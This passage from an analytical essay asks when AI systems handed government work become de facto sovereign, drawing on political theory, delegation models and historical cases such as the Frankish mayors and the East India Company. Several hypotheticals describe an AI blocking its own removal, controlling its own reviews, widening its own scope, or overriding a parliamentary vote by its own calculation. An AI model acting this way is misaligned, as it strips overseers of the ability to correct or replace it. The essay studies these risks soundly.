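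The ability to block decisions can matter too. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), an earlier RAND paper, examined formal powers both to initiate action and to prevent it. Requiring four votes instead of three on the five-seat committee might look like a safeguard, but it would let two AI members voting together block any proposal, including one to remove them. They still couldn't pass anything alone.

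### The steps from delegation to permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a path on which people transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. In their account, each step needs separate support, including the claim that the loss is permanent, because people may delegate a great deal and still be able to challenge decisions or replace the system.

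Applying the ordinary multiplication rule for probabilities to this path gives:

P(permanent loss by this path) = P(transfer) × P(lost influence | transfer) × P(no way back | transfer and lost influence)

The vertical bar means "given that". Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate these probabilities. If each were 50%, the result would be 12.5%, and if each were 80%, it would be about 51%. So people who think every step is fairly likely can still disagree a lot about the outcome.

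The conditions matter because the same causes can affect several steps. Suppose people would be unable to reverse course in 20% of all futures, but in 60% of those where they had already lost influence. Using 20% for the last step would make the risk look a third of its true size. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this error by not assuming the steps are independent.

They also distinguish how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep or regain it. A ministry might rely on AI for nearly every decision but still have an archive, a working older system and retired clerks willing to return. In another, staff might still make most decisions, but everyone who could run the ministry without AI has been dismissed. People have less influence in the first ministry today, but perhaps a better chance of recovering it. Observation can't fully settle which ministry is worse off,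 since failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

### What the models leave out

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out coercion. It assumes that an informed delegator who overrules a subordinate always gets their way, but Frederick the Great knew what he wanted and ordered it, and his officials still didn't do it. Similarly, three committee members with enough votes to win have little power if nobody carries out their decision. Coleman warned that analysing the power given by rules isn't enough to predict behaviour. Shulman thought control of the police and army was essential to the argument about gradual disempowerment, and these models would need a separate assumption to include it.

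Collusion is another gap in these models. Weber described rulers who kept one expert in check by consulting others, but that works only if the experts don't act together. Aghion and Tirole treat the subordinates' tasks as independent. In the five-seat committee, counting trios doesn't show whether the two AI members vote separately. If all five members voted independently and at random, each would be on the winning side about 69% of the time. If the two AI members always voted the same way, they would win about 88% of the time, because they would lose only when all three humans voted against them. Two copies of the same model might vote alike without conspiring.

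Finally, we have no data for fitting these models to a real government. Aghion and Tirole regarded measuring real authority as the main difficulty in testing their theory, and noted that counting reversals can mislead, because subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject. Their *a* is similarly hard to estimate, because a minister learns only by investigating how often the system's interests differ from the minister's own. At the 14.5% rate in the table, a thousand housing cases would produce about 14 disagreements, and a fall in *a* from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise that to about 69, which the minister would probably notice. But if the system drafted ten regulations a year, the expected number of disagreements would rise only from about 0.14 to 0.69, and the minister could easily go a year or more without seeing one.

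## Tests for when a delegate has become the sovereign

A delegate can make most of the decisions without being the ruler. The strong, mostly aligned system in the earlier example decides 81% of cases and leaves the minister better off, as a good deputy would. Real authority has moved to the system, but the fourth step of the thesis is the stronger claim that sovereignty moves too. Sovereignty is the final power to decide in a political community, including the power to decide who may decide what. People have disagreed for centuries about how to tell who has it.

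Much of the disagreement starts from a distinction between sovereignty and government that the French jurist Jean Bodin drew in the 1560s and 1570s. Government is the everyday work of running a state. A sovereign can hand all of it to someone else and remain sovereign, so we can't tell whether an AI system has become sovereign by counting its tasks. Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) traces the distinction from Bodin through Thomas Hobbes and Jean-Jacques Rousseau to the French and American revolutions.

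Republican Rome sometimes appointed a dictator with sweeping powers for a short fixed term. As Richard Bourke explains in *Revising the Cambridge School* (2016), Bodin thought the Roman people stayed sovereign throughout because the dictator's power was temporary. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius replied that sovereignty doesn't have to be perpetual, so the dictator held it for the whole term. An AI system on a three-year contract would raise the same dispute. Bodin could have called its work mere administration, provided the contract really ended, while Grotius could have called the system sovereign for three years.

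### Hobbes's sleeping king

Hobbes, in *De Cive* (1642), argued that a crowd counts as a people, able to hold power, only while it has a settled way to meet and vote. If everyone goes home without naming the next time and place, what remains is "a dissolute multitude" with no rights as a body. He then considered a people that elects a ruler for life or for a shorter term, and compared it to a king who goes to sleep and leaves a deputy in charge. He distinguished four arrangements:

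- **No later meeting.** The people don't fix a time and place to meet after the ruler's death. The ruler has absolute power and can choose a successor, like the deputy of a king who never wakes.
- **A meeting after the ruler's death.** The ruler has only the use of power. The people still own it and take it back at the meeting, as a king does on waking.
- **Meetings during the ruler's term.** The ruler is just the people's chief officer, and they can dismiss him early, as a king who is awake can dismiss his deputy.
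- **Meetings only when the ruler calls them.** The ruler has absolute power from the start, like the deputy of a king who can't wake without the deputy's consent.

The ruler might do exactly the same work under all four. The test is whether the people can meet again without the ruler's permission. If they can't, even the ruler's promise to call a meeting makes no difference, because the people no longer exist as a body that could hold the ruler to it.

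If the housing ministry reviews its AI system only when the system reports a fall in its own accuracy, the system controls when it is reviewed. A review on the same date every year, using files the auditors pick, would avoid this. Hobbes also thought that the gaps between meetings had to be short enough that no danger could arise in them, unless someone held power in the meantime. A yearly review might suit an office of clerks, but a fast AI system could apply a bad rule to every claimant in the country before the next review.

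Taken literally, Hobbes's test would find that almost no AI system in a democracy has become sovereign, because parliaments and electorates already have fixed dates on which they act. But the analogy depends on the sleeping king being able to resume governing when he wakes, which he couldn't do if only his deputy knew how to run the kingdom.

### Rousseau's two votes

Rousseau was more suspicious of the deputy. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that every government constantly pushes against the sovereign people and eventually takes their place, because no other organised body pushes back. In the chapter *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, he described how rulers can do this without openly breaking the law, by extending their rights while seeming only to use them. They prevent assemblies in the name of public order, then take the silence of frightened people as support.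 His example was the decemvirs, ten Roman officials elected for one year and kept on for a second, who tried to stay in power by forbidding the people to assemble.

Rousseau accepted that silence can be a form of consent. In his view, an old law stays in force because the people could repeal it and haven't. That reasoning works only if they really could. If parliament leaves an AI system's powers alone for ten years, this is good evidence of consent if it could have withdrawn them at any time, but much weaker evidence if withdrawing them would have stopped everyone's payments.

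His remedy was periodic assemblies that would meet without a summons and that the government couldn't cancel or postpone without openly breaking the law. The stronger the government, the more often they should meet. Each would open with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave the current people in charge of it. The government's powers would be suspended while the assembly met.

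Tuck argues that Rousseau did not want to demand constant political participation. Rousseau told the citizens of Geneva that they were merchants and artisans, too busy to govern themselves as ancient peoples had. They could leave government to others as long as they kept the vote on fundamental laws. He also warned them that wanting to be rid of all public effort meant wanting to stop being free.

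A parliament could adapt his remedy fairly easily. Every few years it would vote on whether AI should decide housing claims at all, and then on whether the current system should continue to do so. Separate votes would let members reject a supplier without rejecting automation, or the reverse. Suspending the system during the debate would be harder, but probably more useful. If the ministry couldn't pay anyone that week, members would learn before voting that it depended on the system.

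Rousseau thought governments usurp power because their members share an interest in having more of it. An AI system may not have that interest, but his remedy of periodic votes would also help if power accumulated without anyone intending it, because the votes would force someone to look at all the handovers together.

### Four other tests

The English legal philosopher John Austin defined the sovereign as the person or body whom most of a society habitually obeys, and who doesn't habitually obey anyone else. H. L. A. Hart restated this doctrine before criticising it in "Sovereign and Subject", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Applying this test to the ministry means asking whose instructions claimants and clerks follow, and whether the system in turn follows anyone's. A system that accepts new instructions from the minister every month isn't sovereign on this test. But when claimants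 comply with letters that the system wrote and the minister nominally sent, their habit of obedience looks the same whether the minister or the system is in charge.

Hart objected that habit can't explain why a new ruler's first order counts as law, because nobody is yet in the habit of obeying it. He argued that officials share a "rule of recognition", a standard for identifying what counts as law, and criticise colleagues who depart from it. In Britain the standard includes whatever Parliament enacts. One could apply Hart's test by listening to how clerks justify decisions. A clerk who says that a payment is correct because the regulations require it still treats the regulations as the source of law, even if the system interpreted them for her. If she says it is correct because the system decided it, and her colleagues treat any reading of the regulations that differs from the system's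 as an error, the system may have become the source of law.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, defined the sovereign in *Political Theology* (1922) as whoever decides on the exception, meaning both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Suppose a flood destroys thousands of homes, along with the documents that prove who lived in them. Someone has to decide whether to waive the usual proof of address. If the minister can do that, the minister passes Schmitt's test. But if the system treats the claims as ordinary and rejects them all, the minister could learn of the emergency too late to decide anything. Schmitt also assumed that one party must have the last word, while many constitutions divide emergency powers among governments, parliaments and courts.

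One test in international law is whether a ruler has effective control of the country, as an arbitration involving Costa Rica illustrates. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the Secretary of War, overthrew the president. He held an election, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, including an oil concession and a debt to the Royal Bank of Canada, and Britain took up the claims of the oil company and the bank. *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), the arbitration award, records Britain's argument that Tinoco had run the whole country peacefully and without a rival, and that its people had acquiesced. Costa Rica answered that his rule violated the constitution of 1871 and that Britain had never recognised his government.

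William Howard Taft, the American Chief Justice, was the sole arbitrator. According to a summary by Casebriefs, a website for law students, he held that a government in peaceful *de facto* control needn't conform to an earlier constitution, and that it keeps its *de facto* status even if other countries refuse to recognise it. Britain still lost the bank claim. The *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases* reports that Taft found the bank's transactions "full of irregularities". So Tinoco's control made him the government, but not everything he did was binding on his successors.

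For an AI system, the equivalent evidence would be stable administration that nobody contests, whatever the constitution provides. But the legal test suits coups better than gradual handovers. Tinoco took power openly and replaced the president, and a legal authority whom Taft quoted describes a *de facto* government as one that has "completely taken the place" of the regular authorities. An AI system that works under a minister's signature leaves those authorities in place, so a tribunal would have little reason to check whether they were really governing.

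### Five questions

Each of these tests picks out something that matters, and each can miss a delegate that another would catch. Together they suggest five questions to ask about any delegate:

1. Can the delegator revoke the power in law?
2. Can the delegator revoke it in practice?
3. Who decides cases that nobody foresaw?
4. Who sets the delegate's scope?
5. Whom do people obey when the delegator and the delegate conflict?

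The question about legal revocation comes from Hobbes and Rousseau, and the one about practice comes from the weakness in Hobbes's analogy. The question about unforeseen cases comes from Schmitt's idea of the exception. The question about scope is who decides what the delegate may decide, which is the core of Bodin's idea of sovereignty. The question about obedience draws on Austin, Hart and the Tinoco award. The table applies the five questions to a central bank, an aircraft autopilot, bond markets, and a version of the housing ministry's system that drafts, decides and enforces welfare rules.

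| Question | Bank of England | Aircraft autopilot | Bond markets | AI welfare system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable in law? | Yes, by Act of Parliament | Yes, by the pilot | Nobody granted the power | Yes, by statute |
| Revocable in practice? | Yes, at some economic cost | Usually within seconds | Only by needing investors less | Only if people can run payments without it |
| Who decides unforeseen cases? | The Bank, with a Treasury reserve power | The pilot | Nobody, since investors act separately | The system, unless it refers them |
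| Who sets the scope? | Parliament and the Treasury | Manufacturers, regulators and airlines | Nobody | The minister, often using the system's draft |
| Whom do people obey in a conflict? | The Treasury, if it uses that power | The pilot | The government, which may itself give way | Whoever controls the payments |

The Bank of England has great power over the economy, but the government sets its inflation target and can give it orders in extreme economic circumstances. The European Central Bank is closer to being sovereign. Changing its mandate normally requires every member state of the European Union to agree to a treaty amendment. The treaties tell it to keep prices stable, but the bank itself decided that this means inflation of 2%. In 2012 it also responded to an unforeseen situation by announcing a programme to buy the bonds of struggling governments. Critics said this went beyond its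 powers. The EU's Court of Justice, not the bank, decided that question, and it upheld the programme in 2015.

An autopilot isn't sovereign, although it does most of the flying. But even when people can take control by pressing a button, a delegation that is revocable in law can be hard to revoke in practice. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had full control of the aircraft but stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Welfare officials who got their powers back in the middle of a system failure might have the same trouble using them.

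Bond markets can defeat a government without holding any delegated power. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and investors sold its bonds. Within four weeks it had dropped most of the cuts and the prime minister had announced her resignation. No investor had ordered this. Austin's *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832) defines a command as a wish backed by the power and the purpose to harm anyone who ignores it, and investors who sell to avoid losses aren't punishing anybody. They limited what the government could do but didn't decide what it should do instead, so it seems wrong to call them its sovereign.

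### Where the tests disagree

The tests would give the most divergent answers for a welfare system whose statute is intact but whose work no humans could take over. Hobbes would still have considered parliament sovereign, because it meets on schedule and can repeal the system's powers. Hart's test would probably give the same answer as long as officials cited the statute. A test of effective control would point to the system, or to the company that runs it. Schmitt's answer would depend on who made the emergency decisions after the flood.

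Obeying a delegate over a human does not necessarily make it the sovereign. International aviation rules generally require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance system when its instruction contradicts an air traffic controller's, but people wrote those rules and can change them. Looking for such conflicts can also miss a delegate that has become the sovereign, because none may arise if its advice is persuasive enough or its supervisors have stopped checking. Deciding unforeseen cases is weak evidence too, because doctors, judges and junior officials do it routinely.

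Scope and practical revocation deserve the most weight. Suppose the welfare system drafts a regulation that lets it decide appeals against its own decisions, and the minister signs because the appeals office has a backlog. The system has widened its scope, made itself harder to replace and removed the people most likely to overrule it. If the ministry could still replace it with another system or its own clerks within a year, the minister's mistake is reversible. If nobody could do so, and only the system can draft the rules that define its powers, there is a serious case for calling it the *de facto* sovereign over welfare.

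A system that passes these tests in welfare is sovereign only over welfare, not over the country. For Bodin, sovereignty covers the whole state, and a parliament that has lost one ministry still controls the budget, the courts and the police. For AI to govern the country, the same loss of control would have to extend across enough of government that no remaining human institution could reverse it. It also matters whose choices determine the system's scope. If a supplier can rewrite the system's aims overnight, the best answer is the supplier, which was Wiener's objection.

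### Can something without a will be sovereign?

Austin would probably have rejected the idea that an AI system could become the sovereign. He thought a command expresses the wish of a rational being, and that law can work only on beings with enough reason to understand its purpose. A letter from an AI system threatening to stop someone's housing support has the form of a command, but if the system has no wishes, then on Austin's account either the minister is commanding or nobody is.

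Hobbes distinguished the natural will of a person from the political will of an assembly, which he called artificial. When an assembly votes for something wicked, he held, the members who voted for it are guilty, not the city. An assembly can therefore be sovereign without having a mind of its own, provided it has a procedure for making decisions and people have bound themselves to accept them. The analogy with AI is incomplete, because an assembly's artificial will is made from its members' natural wills, and an AI system may have no members who vote or could be blamed.

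The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt thought people could be ruled without any person ruling them. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she described bureaucracy as rule by nobody and warned that it could be one of the most tyrannical forms of rule. In *On Violence* (1970), she explained that it leaves no one who could answer for what is being done. If a claimant loses her home because each office relied on the previous one's output, she has been governed, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

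The people in Arendt's bureaucracy could in principle refuse to carry out an order. Replacing them with AI would remove that possibility, so her worry applies more strongly. Someone who insists that a sovereign must have a will can call the outcome "rule by nobody" instead. The five questions apply either way, since they concern whose decisions take effect and who could change them.

### Sovereignty might dissolve instead of moving

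Looking for a new sovereign may also be a mistake. Martin Loughlin, reviewing Tuck in the *London Review of Books* in 2016, argued that sovereignty has no specific location and described it as the absolute authority of the relations between a people and its governing institutions. On that view, it can't pass from a minister to an AI system, though the relations could decay until the word "sovereignty" no longer describes anything. Writing before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, he asked whether the language of sovereignty would survive if people no longer felt they could leave.

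Britain did leave the EU in January 2020, more than three years after the referendum. The power was revocable in practice as well as in law, though slowly and at considerable cost. But Britain had a legal procedure for leaving and civil servants who could write replacement rules. A government that had automated most of its administration might still have the legal procedure but lack civil servants who could write the rules.

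Sovereignty could also split. Neil Walker (2018), in *When sovereigns stir*, uses the term "rationing" for attempts by bodies such as the EU to divide sovereignty among overlapping authorities. Separate AI systems for tax, housing and border control could produce something similar by accident. Each would effectively settle matters in its own field, and no person or system could settle a dispute between them.

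*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control broadly enough to cover these outcomes, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and keep resetting them. A group can lose control because its members can no longer come together to choose goals, which is very close to Hobbes's dissolved multitude. It can also lose control because it gets poor information, can't intervene effectively, or relies on parts that pursue different aims. A group can lose control in any of these ways without an AI system gaining it; for example, a disruption could leave both people and machines unable to steer anything.

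Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A parliament that no longer understands how the system ranks cases may still be able to choose between shorter queues and more careful decisions, and get what it chooses. Automating a task is therefore not always a loss of sovereignty.

The definition by Chin and colleagues is more permissive than Hobbes's test in one respect, because it allows that people might stay in control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Suppose a well-meaning system has reliably achieved every goal that people have set for it, but could refuse a new one. Hobbes would have said that these people had already lost their power, like the king who can't wake without his deputy's consent. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, whether they are still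 in control depends on whether they can really reset their goals. The system's past success is poor evidence that they can if they have never asked it for something it would refuse.

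## Historical cases of delegates who came to rule

The mayors of the palace in the Frankish kingdom, the shoguns in Japan, the East India Company in Bengal and the prime minister in Britain were all delegates who came to rule in place of the people they served. Their histories show what each delegator handed over, why it was hard to take back, and how long it took anyone to admit the change.

### The Frankish mayors of the palace

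The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France, the Low Countries and western Germany, until 751. According to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Mayor of the Palace* (1911), Frankish landowners with several estates employed a chief steward to run them and collect the revenue. The king's steward became known as the mayor of the palace, and his job kept growing. He judged people who lived at court. He acted as guardian to kings who inherited as children, and tried to keep a guardian's powers after they grew up. By the seventh century he headed the administration, helped choose the counts and dukes, and often commanded the army.

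At first this wasn't enough for a mayor to replace the royal family. In 656 the mayor Grimoald exiled the young heir to Ireland and put his own son on the throne, but a king from another part of the realm later captured and executed him. Grimoald's relatives waited almost a century before they tried again. One of them, Charles Martel, beat the last rival mayor in 718 and then chose the kings himself. When the king died in 737, Charles didn't appoint another. His sons Pippin and Carloman faced revolts after his death, and in 743 they put a Merovingian, Childeric III, back on the throne, perhaps to make their rule look more legitimate.

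Einhard describes these last kings in *The Life of Charlemagne*. The king sat on his throne with his long hair and beard, and gave ambassadors answers that others had suggested or even imposed. He owned one small estate, and otherwise lived on what the mayor allowed him.

According to the *Annals of Lorsch* (1905), a translation of Frankish annals in the Internet Medieval Sourcebook, Pippin sent two churchmen to Pope Zachary in 749 to ask about kings who had the title but no real authority. The pope replied that it would be better for the man who had the power to be called king. In 751 Pippin took the throne, and Childeric's hair was cut off and he was sent to a monastery. Three years later a new pope, Stephen, anointed Pippin and his sons after Pippin promised to defend the Roman church against the Lombards.

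Pippin's question is almost exactly the one about *de jure* and *de facto* power, but he may never have asked it. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, accepts that Pippin became king but doubts that the pope was involved in 751 at all. A review of a book on the change of dynasty, *Becher and Jarnut, eds., Der Dynastiewechsel von 751* (2007), points out that no truly contemporary narrative survives, and that the success of Pippin and his son influenced the accounts that do. Einhard, writing in about 817, credits the deposition to Pope Stephen, who took office only in 752. Still, McKitterick (2004), in *Kingship and the writing of history*, notes that the accounts stress the consent of Pippin's supporters and the approval of the pope, so later writers evidently didn't think that power alone gave a new king a good enough claim to the throne.

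Historians also disagree about how powerless the late Merovingians were. The same review reports that Theo Kölzer, who edited their charters, considers them as idle as tradition holds. The reviewer is unconvinced, because court judgments from the reign of Childebert III suggest that the king still had some authority. In the sixteenth century, the lawyer François Hotman suspected that Pippin and his sons had found clever writers to exaggerate the laziness of the kings they replaced. Similarly, if an AI system kept a ministry's records, it could be the source of most of the evidence that officials couldn't have managed without it.

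### The Japanese shoguns

A shogun was a general whom the Japanese emperor commissioned to use force in his name. In 1185 the imperial court let the warlord Minamoto no Yoritomo place his own men in the provinces as military governors and estate stewards, and in 1192 it made him shogun. Yoritomo had just won a civil war, so the court could hardly refuse, but it also needed someone to keep order and make sure rents arrived.

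In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to take power back. He called on the country's warriors to attack the shogunate, but most of them sided with the government that had given them their land rights. The shogunate's army took the capital, Kyoto, within weeks and sent Go-Toba into exile. By then the shoguns were themselves figureheads, often children, and regents from the Hōjō family governed in their name. Another emperor, Go-Daigo, did overthrow the shogunate in 1333 with the help of generals who changed sides. One of those generals turned on him within three years and founded a new shogunate.

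The Tokugawa family, which held the office of shogun from 1603, supervised the court more closely. It controlled the court's income, posted an official in Kyoto to watch it, and in 1615 issued rules requiring the emperor to devote himself to learning. The idea that the emperor had entrusted the whole government to the shogun became important much later. In 1788 the shogunate's chief minister, Matsudaira Sadanobu, advised a teenage shogun that he held the country in trust from the court. This idea gave the shogun a better claim to rule than conquest did, but it also implied that the court could ask for the country back.

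That implication mattered after the United States sent warships in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. In 1858 the shogunate asked the court to approve a trade treaty, and the court refused. After more than 250 years of Tokugawa rule, people had started to doubt that the shogunate had a mandate, so it sought formal confirmation of its authority and got part of what it wanted in 1863 and 1864.

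On 9 November 1867 the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, petitioned to return the government to the emperor, who accepted the next day. Yoshinobu expected to stay in charge because the court had no means of governing, and for about eight weeks he did. The emperor had legally taken back all the authority delegated to the shogun, but very little changed in practice. The court asked the shogunate to go on handling urgent business and diplomacy, and the shogunate signed a new tariff treaty with Russia.

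Removing Japan's shogunate took an army. On 3 January 1868 the Satsuma domain and its allies, which had their own soldiers and revenue, took control of the court and had it abolish the shogunate. They then won a civil war that lasted until June 1869. The emperor was 15 when the shogunate fell, and the men who had fought in his name did most of the governing afterwards.

### The East India Company

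The East India Company, a London trading corporation, received its authority from two delegators. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect their revenue and administer civil justice. In return, the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. As in Japan, the delegator had little choice, because the Company's army had defeated his side at the Battle of Buxar ten months earlier.

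At first, Indian officials still collected the revenue, and the nawab, who governed Bengal, remained responsible for policing and criminal justice. But the revenue now paid for the Company's army, which nobody in Bengal could match. The Company kept collecting revenue during the famine of 1769–70, which killed millions by most estimates. In 1772 it took over collection directly, and around the same time it stopped paying the emperor. It continued to mint coins in a Mughal emperor's name until 1835.

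Parliament took 85 years to recover control of the Company. One obstacle was that a letter to Calcutta and the reply could take a year or more. Another was that the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament got its chance to intervene when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, and required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, government and war. In 1784 Pitt's India Act created a Board of Control, which could read the Company's papers and change its instructions on how to govern.

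In 1813 Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly on trade with India and declared the Crown sovereign over the Company's territories. In 1833 it ended the Company's trading, leaving government as its only business. After a large rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's governing powers to the Crown.

In 1858 the Crown took over the Company's officials and army, and most of them carried on with the same work, so Parliament didn't have to learn how to run Bengal. The third step of the thesis, in which taking power back becomes impractical, is therefore harder to reach than it seems, because a delegator may only need to change whom the people doing the work answer to. But power didn't return to the Mughal emperor, from whom the Company had got it. Rebels in 1857 had proclaimed the last emperor their leader, and the British exiled him. The people of Bengal had no vote in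 the Company or in the British government that replaced it.

### The British prime minister

Historians usually count Robert Walpole, who led the Treasury from 1721 to 1742, as Britain's first prime minister. Walpole denied that he was one. The term was an insult, implying that he had usurped the king's place. In 1741 his opponents in the House of Lords protested, correctly, that no such office existed in law.

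George I had stopped attending cabinet meetings regularly in about 1717, so a minister had to run them and report back to him. Walpole also had Treasury jobs and pensions to hand out, which helped him keep a majority in the House of Commons. The king couldn't raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, so he needed Walpole to deliver votes. Members of Parliament found Walpole useful because he had the king's favour.

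The monarch could still dismiss a government. George III did so in December 1783, over a bill to reform the East India Company. He chose William Pitt the Younger as prime minister, and Pitt won an election within months and passed the India Act. William IV was the last monarch to dismiss a prime minister. In 1834 he dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and chose Robert Peel, but Peel failed to win a majority at the next election, and Melbourne was back in office by April 1835. The two kings had the same legal power, but between 1783 and 1834 the Crown had lost much of its patronage, and the Reform Act of 1832 had abolished many of the small constituencies that patrons controlled.

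Parliament took much longer to put the office into law. A 1917 statute mentioned the prime minister in providing a country house for the holder, and a 1937 statute added a salary. The rules about what a prime minister may do are still mostly constitutional conventions, which officials treat as binding although courts don't enforce them.

This case counts against the view that accumulated delegation is bad in itself. The monarch lost real authority in small steps, as the thesis describes, and few people in Britain want to reverse the change. The prime minister had to answer to the Commons from early on, and Walpole resigned in 1742 after losing votes there. As more people gained the right to vote, they gained some control over an office that had once served the king.

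### What the cases have in common

The table compares how the four delegates held power and how each case ended.

| | Mayors of the palace | Tokugawa shoguns | East India Company | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Ran the royal estates and set the king's allowance | Had vast lands and controlled the court's income | Collected Bengal's land revenue | Ran the Treasury, but the Commons voted the taxes |
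| **Information** | Scripted the king's answers to ambassadors | Ran diplomacy and watched the court | Held records months away from London | Reported cabinet business to the king |
| **Force** | Commanded the army | Had an army | Had an army | Relied on an army that needed Parliament's consent |
| **Figurehead** | Merovingian king | Emperor | Mughal emperor and nawab | Monarch |
| **Outcome** | Took the title in 751 | Fell to rival domains in 1868 | Lost control to Parliament by 1858 | Came to answer to Parliament |

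All four kept a figurehead, probably because a figurehead is easy to keep and gives doubters a reason to obey. Charles Martel ruled without a king from 737, while nobody could challenge him, but his sons installed one in 743 when they faced revolts. A figurehead can also hide when power changed hands. The mayors could have become the rulers at any time between the late seventh century and 751, depending on which test of sovereignty one uses.

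None of these figureheads regained lasting power alone. Go-Toba and William IV had the right to act, but both failed when they tried. The delegates who lost power, or had to share it, faced another body with its own resources, such as the Satsuma domain or the House of Commons. Among the Franks, rival mayors had once filled that role, but none remained by the time Pippin took the throne. The housing ministry's own dependence on the AI system is therefore only part of the problem. It also matters whether a court, a parliament or another department could force a change, and whether that body depends on the same system.

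These four cases can't show how often delegates come to rule, because they are famous for how far the delegation went. Encyclopedia Britannica notes that the queen and every great Frankish landowner also had a steward, and nearly all of them are forgotten. Cardinal Wolsey ran much of the English government for Henry VIII for about 14 years, and the king dismissed him without a fight in 1529.

The cases also give only limited support to the idea of a purely gradual handover. Yoritomo and the Company received their grants after winning their wars, so the grants partly recognised power they had already taken by force. The mayors accumulated duties one by one, but Charles Martel still had to win several battles. Only the prime minister gained power over a long period without an army of his own, and only he ended up accountable. This is some evidence for Shulman's view that control of force is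 essential.

### How AI delegates differ

Ambition drove much of this history. Jinty Nelson, a contributor to the volume on 751, argues that the birth of a son, the future Charlemagne, gave Pippin a reason to abandon his commitment to his nephew and claim the throne for his own line. The Company's employees went to Bengal to get rich. An AI system may have neither motive, which would make the most dramatic of these steps less likely. But its supplier may well have commercial ambitions, and the Company would then be a better comparison for the supplier than for the system.

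An AI system in a housing ministry also has no soldiers and no followers who owe it their land. The mayors and shoguns could reward people for staying loyal during a crisis. Contractors and officials might defend a system that makes their work easier, but they would probably not go to war for it.

Human delegates, however, die, which gave others an opening. When Charles Martel's father died in 714, his father's widow imprisoned him, and nobles in the west of the kingdom appointed their own mayor. An AI system needs no heir, and although its supplier will replace it with a newer version from time to time, this creates an opening only if the ministry uses the occasion to reconsider the delegation. The delegators may also change quickly. Britain had about fifteen housing ministers between 2010 and 2024, and a minister who stays for a year, like a king who inherits as a child, depends on whoever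 was already running things.

Rivalry among AI delegates could also be weaker. The Frankish regions usually had separate mayors who tried to supplant one another, and one family gained control of all the regions only after decades of fighting. Several ministries could end up with copies of the same AI model just by each choosing the best product on the market.

It is harder to judge whether a government could repeat what Parliament did in 1858. Moving control of software from a supplier to the state should be easier than taking over an army, provided the system obeys its new owner and the state has people who can maintain it. But Parliament began by reading the Company's letters, which people had written for other people to understand. An AI system could keep far fuller records than the Company sent to London, but those records might still not explain why it made a decision.

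The handovers in these cases took decades or centuries, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI systems took over comparable work in ten years. Parliament passed its first serious Act eight years after the grant of the *diwani*, and by then the Company had already governed through a famine. A faster handover would leave less time for such a response, but also less time for people to get used to the new arrangement and forget the old one.

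Pippin's route to power looks the least likely for AI. He wanted the title of king, so he had to raise the question of who was really ruling. An AI system would gain nothing from being called a minister, and the human minister would have good reason to keep the job. The shogunate is a closer match. Nearly seven centuries passed between the first shogun's commission and the last shogun's petition to give the power back.

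## How practice creates binding rules: conventions and customary law

By convention, a British prime minister who loses a vote of confidence in the House of Commons must resign or ask for an election. No statute requires this, and no court would order it. The rule grew out of what earlier prime ministers did and what people came to expect of them. An AI system that gained power one task at a time would have no founding document, so anyone who wanted to hold it to a mandate might have to start with its past behavior.

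Suppose an AI system divides a country's hospital budget into about 2,000 allocations a year. The health statutes don't cover what should happen if parliament disagrees with one. In ten years parliament has voted to change twelve allocations, and each time the system has made the change and adjusted the others to fit. In the eleventh year parliament votes to keep a small maternity unit open. The system calculates that the money would save more lives elsewhere and gives the unit nothing. Has it broken a binding rule, or only departed from its usual practice?

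### Precedent, belief and reason

The English jurist A. V. Dicey drew the standard distinction between laws and conventions in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Courts enforce laws but not conventions, which guide how ministers and officials use their legal powers. Dicey thought officials obeyed conventions because breaking one would soon force them to break the law as well. For example, a government that didn't summon Parliament for more than a year would lose its legal authority to keep an army and collect some taxes. Parliament would have a similar hold over the hospital system if it had to approve the total health budget every year, but not if the money arrived automatically.

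The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings doubted that this explained most conventions. In *The Law and the Constitution* (1933), he proposed three questions for deciding whether one exists:

1. What are the precedents?
2. Did the people involved believe that a rule bound them?
3. Is there a reason for the rule?

Jennings thought a single precedent could be enough to establish a convention if there was a good reason for it. A long string of precedents without a reason would not be enough, unless the people involved clearly regarded themselves as bound.

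The hospital system has at most twelve precedents. Its other 19,988 allocations don't count because nobody challenged them, so they didn't test whether it would defer to parliament. Even some of the twelve may be weak, since following parliament is easy when the system's own calculations are nearly neutral. The reason for the rule is strong, because members of parliament answer to voters for how the government spends public money. The remaining requirement, belief, is much harder to establish for software than for a prime minister.

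### Conventions in court

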